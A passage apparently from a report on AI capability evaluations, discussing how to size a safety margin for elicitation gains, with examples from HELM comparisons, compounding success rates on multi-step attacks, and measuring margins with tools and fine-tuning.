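With a dangerous level of 60% and a margin of 15 points, a model that scores 50% would fail the test even though it hasn't reached 60%.

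The obvious way to choose $\Delta$ is to look at past gains from better elicitation. The AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved models as much as training them with 5 to 20 times the compute. To convert that into points on a particular test, an evaluator has to know how the score on that test rises with training compute, which differs from task to task.

A margin based on past models can also be too small for the next one. In the HELM comparison, Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, but a margin based on the other five models might have been only 7 points, the largest gain among them. If a new model is no different in kind from $n$ earlier ones, the chance that it gains more than all of them is $1/(n+1)$, or one in six with five earlier models. New models usually differ in kind, so the chance may be higher than this, although they can also gain less, as the reasoning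 model o3 Mini did.

Tasks with many steps make the problem worse. If an attack requires ten steps in a row and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack 11% of the time. If a better method raises the rate for each step to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 60% of the time. A margin based on the 15-point gain on single steps would be far too small to cover the 49-point gain on the whole attack.

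Many past gains were measured from a plain prompt, so a score from prompt search already includes some of them. Adding the full past gain to that score counts the overlap twice, which is cautious because it raises the estimate. But the past gain may leave out what tools or fine-tuning would add, and it can't include methods not yet invented.

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by measuring the margin on the new model, running the prompt search first and then adding tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning on the same tasks. If these additions raise the score from the prompt search by 15 points, the margin should be at least 15 points, plus an allowance for later methods. A company that hosts its own model can repeat the measurement when a new method appears and withdraw the model if necessary. If the model's weights are public, the first margin has to be large enough to cover all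 future methods, because nobody can recall the copies.
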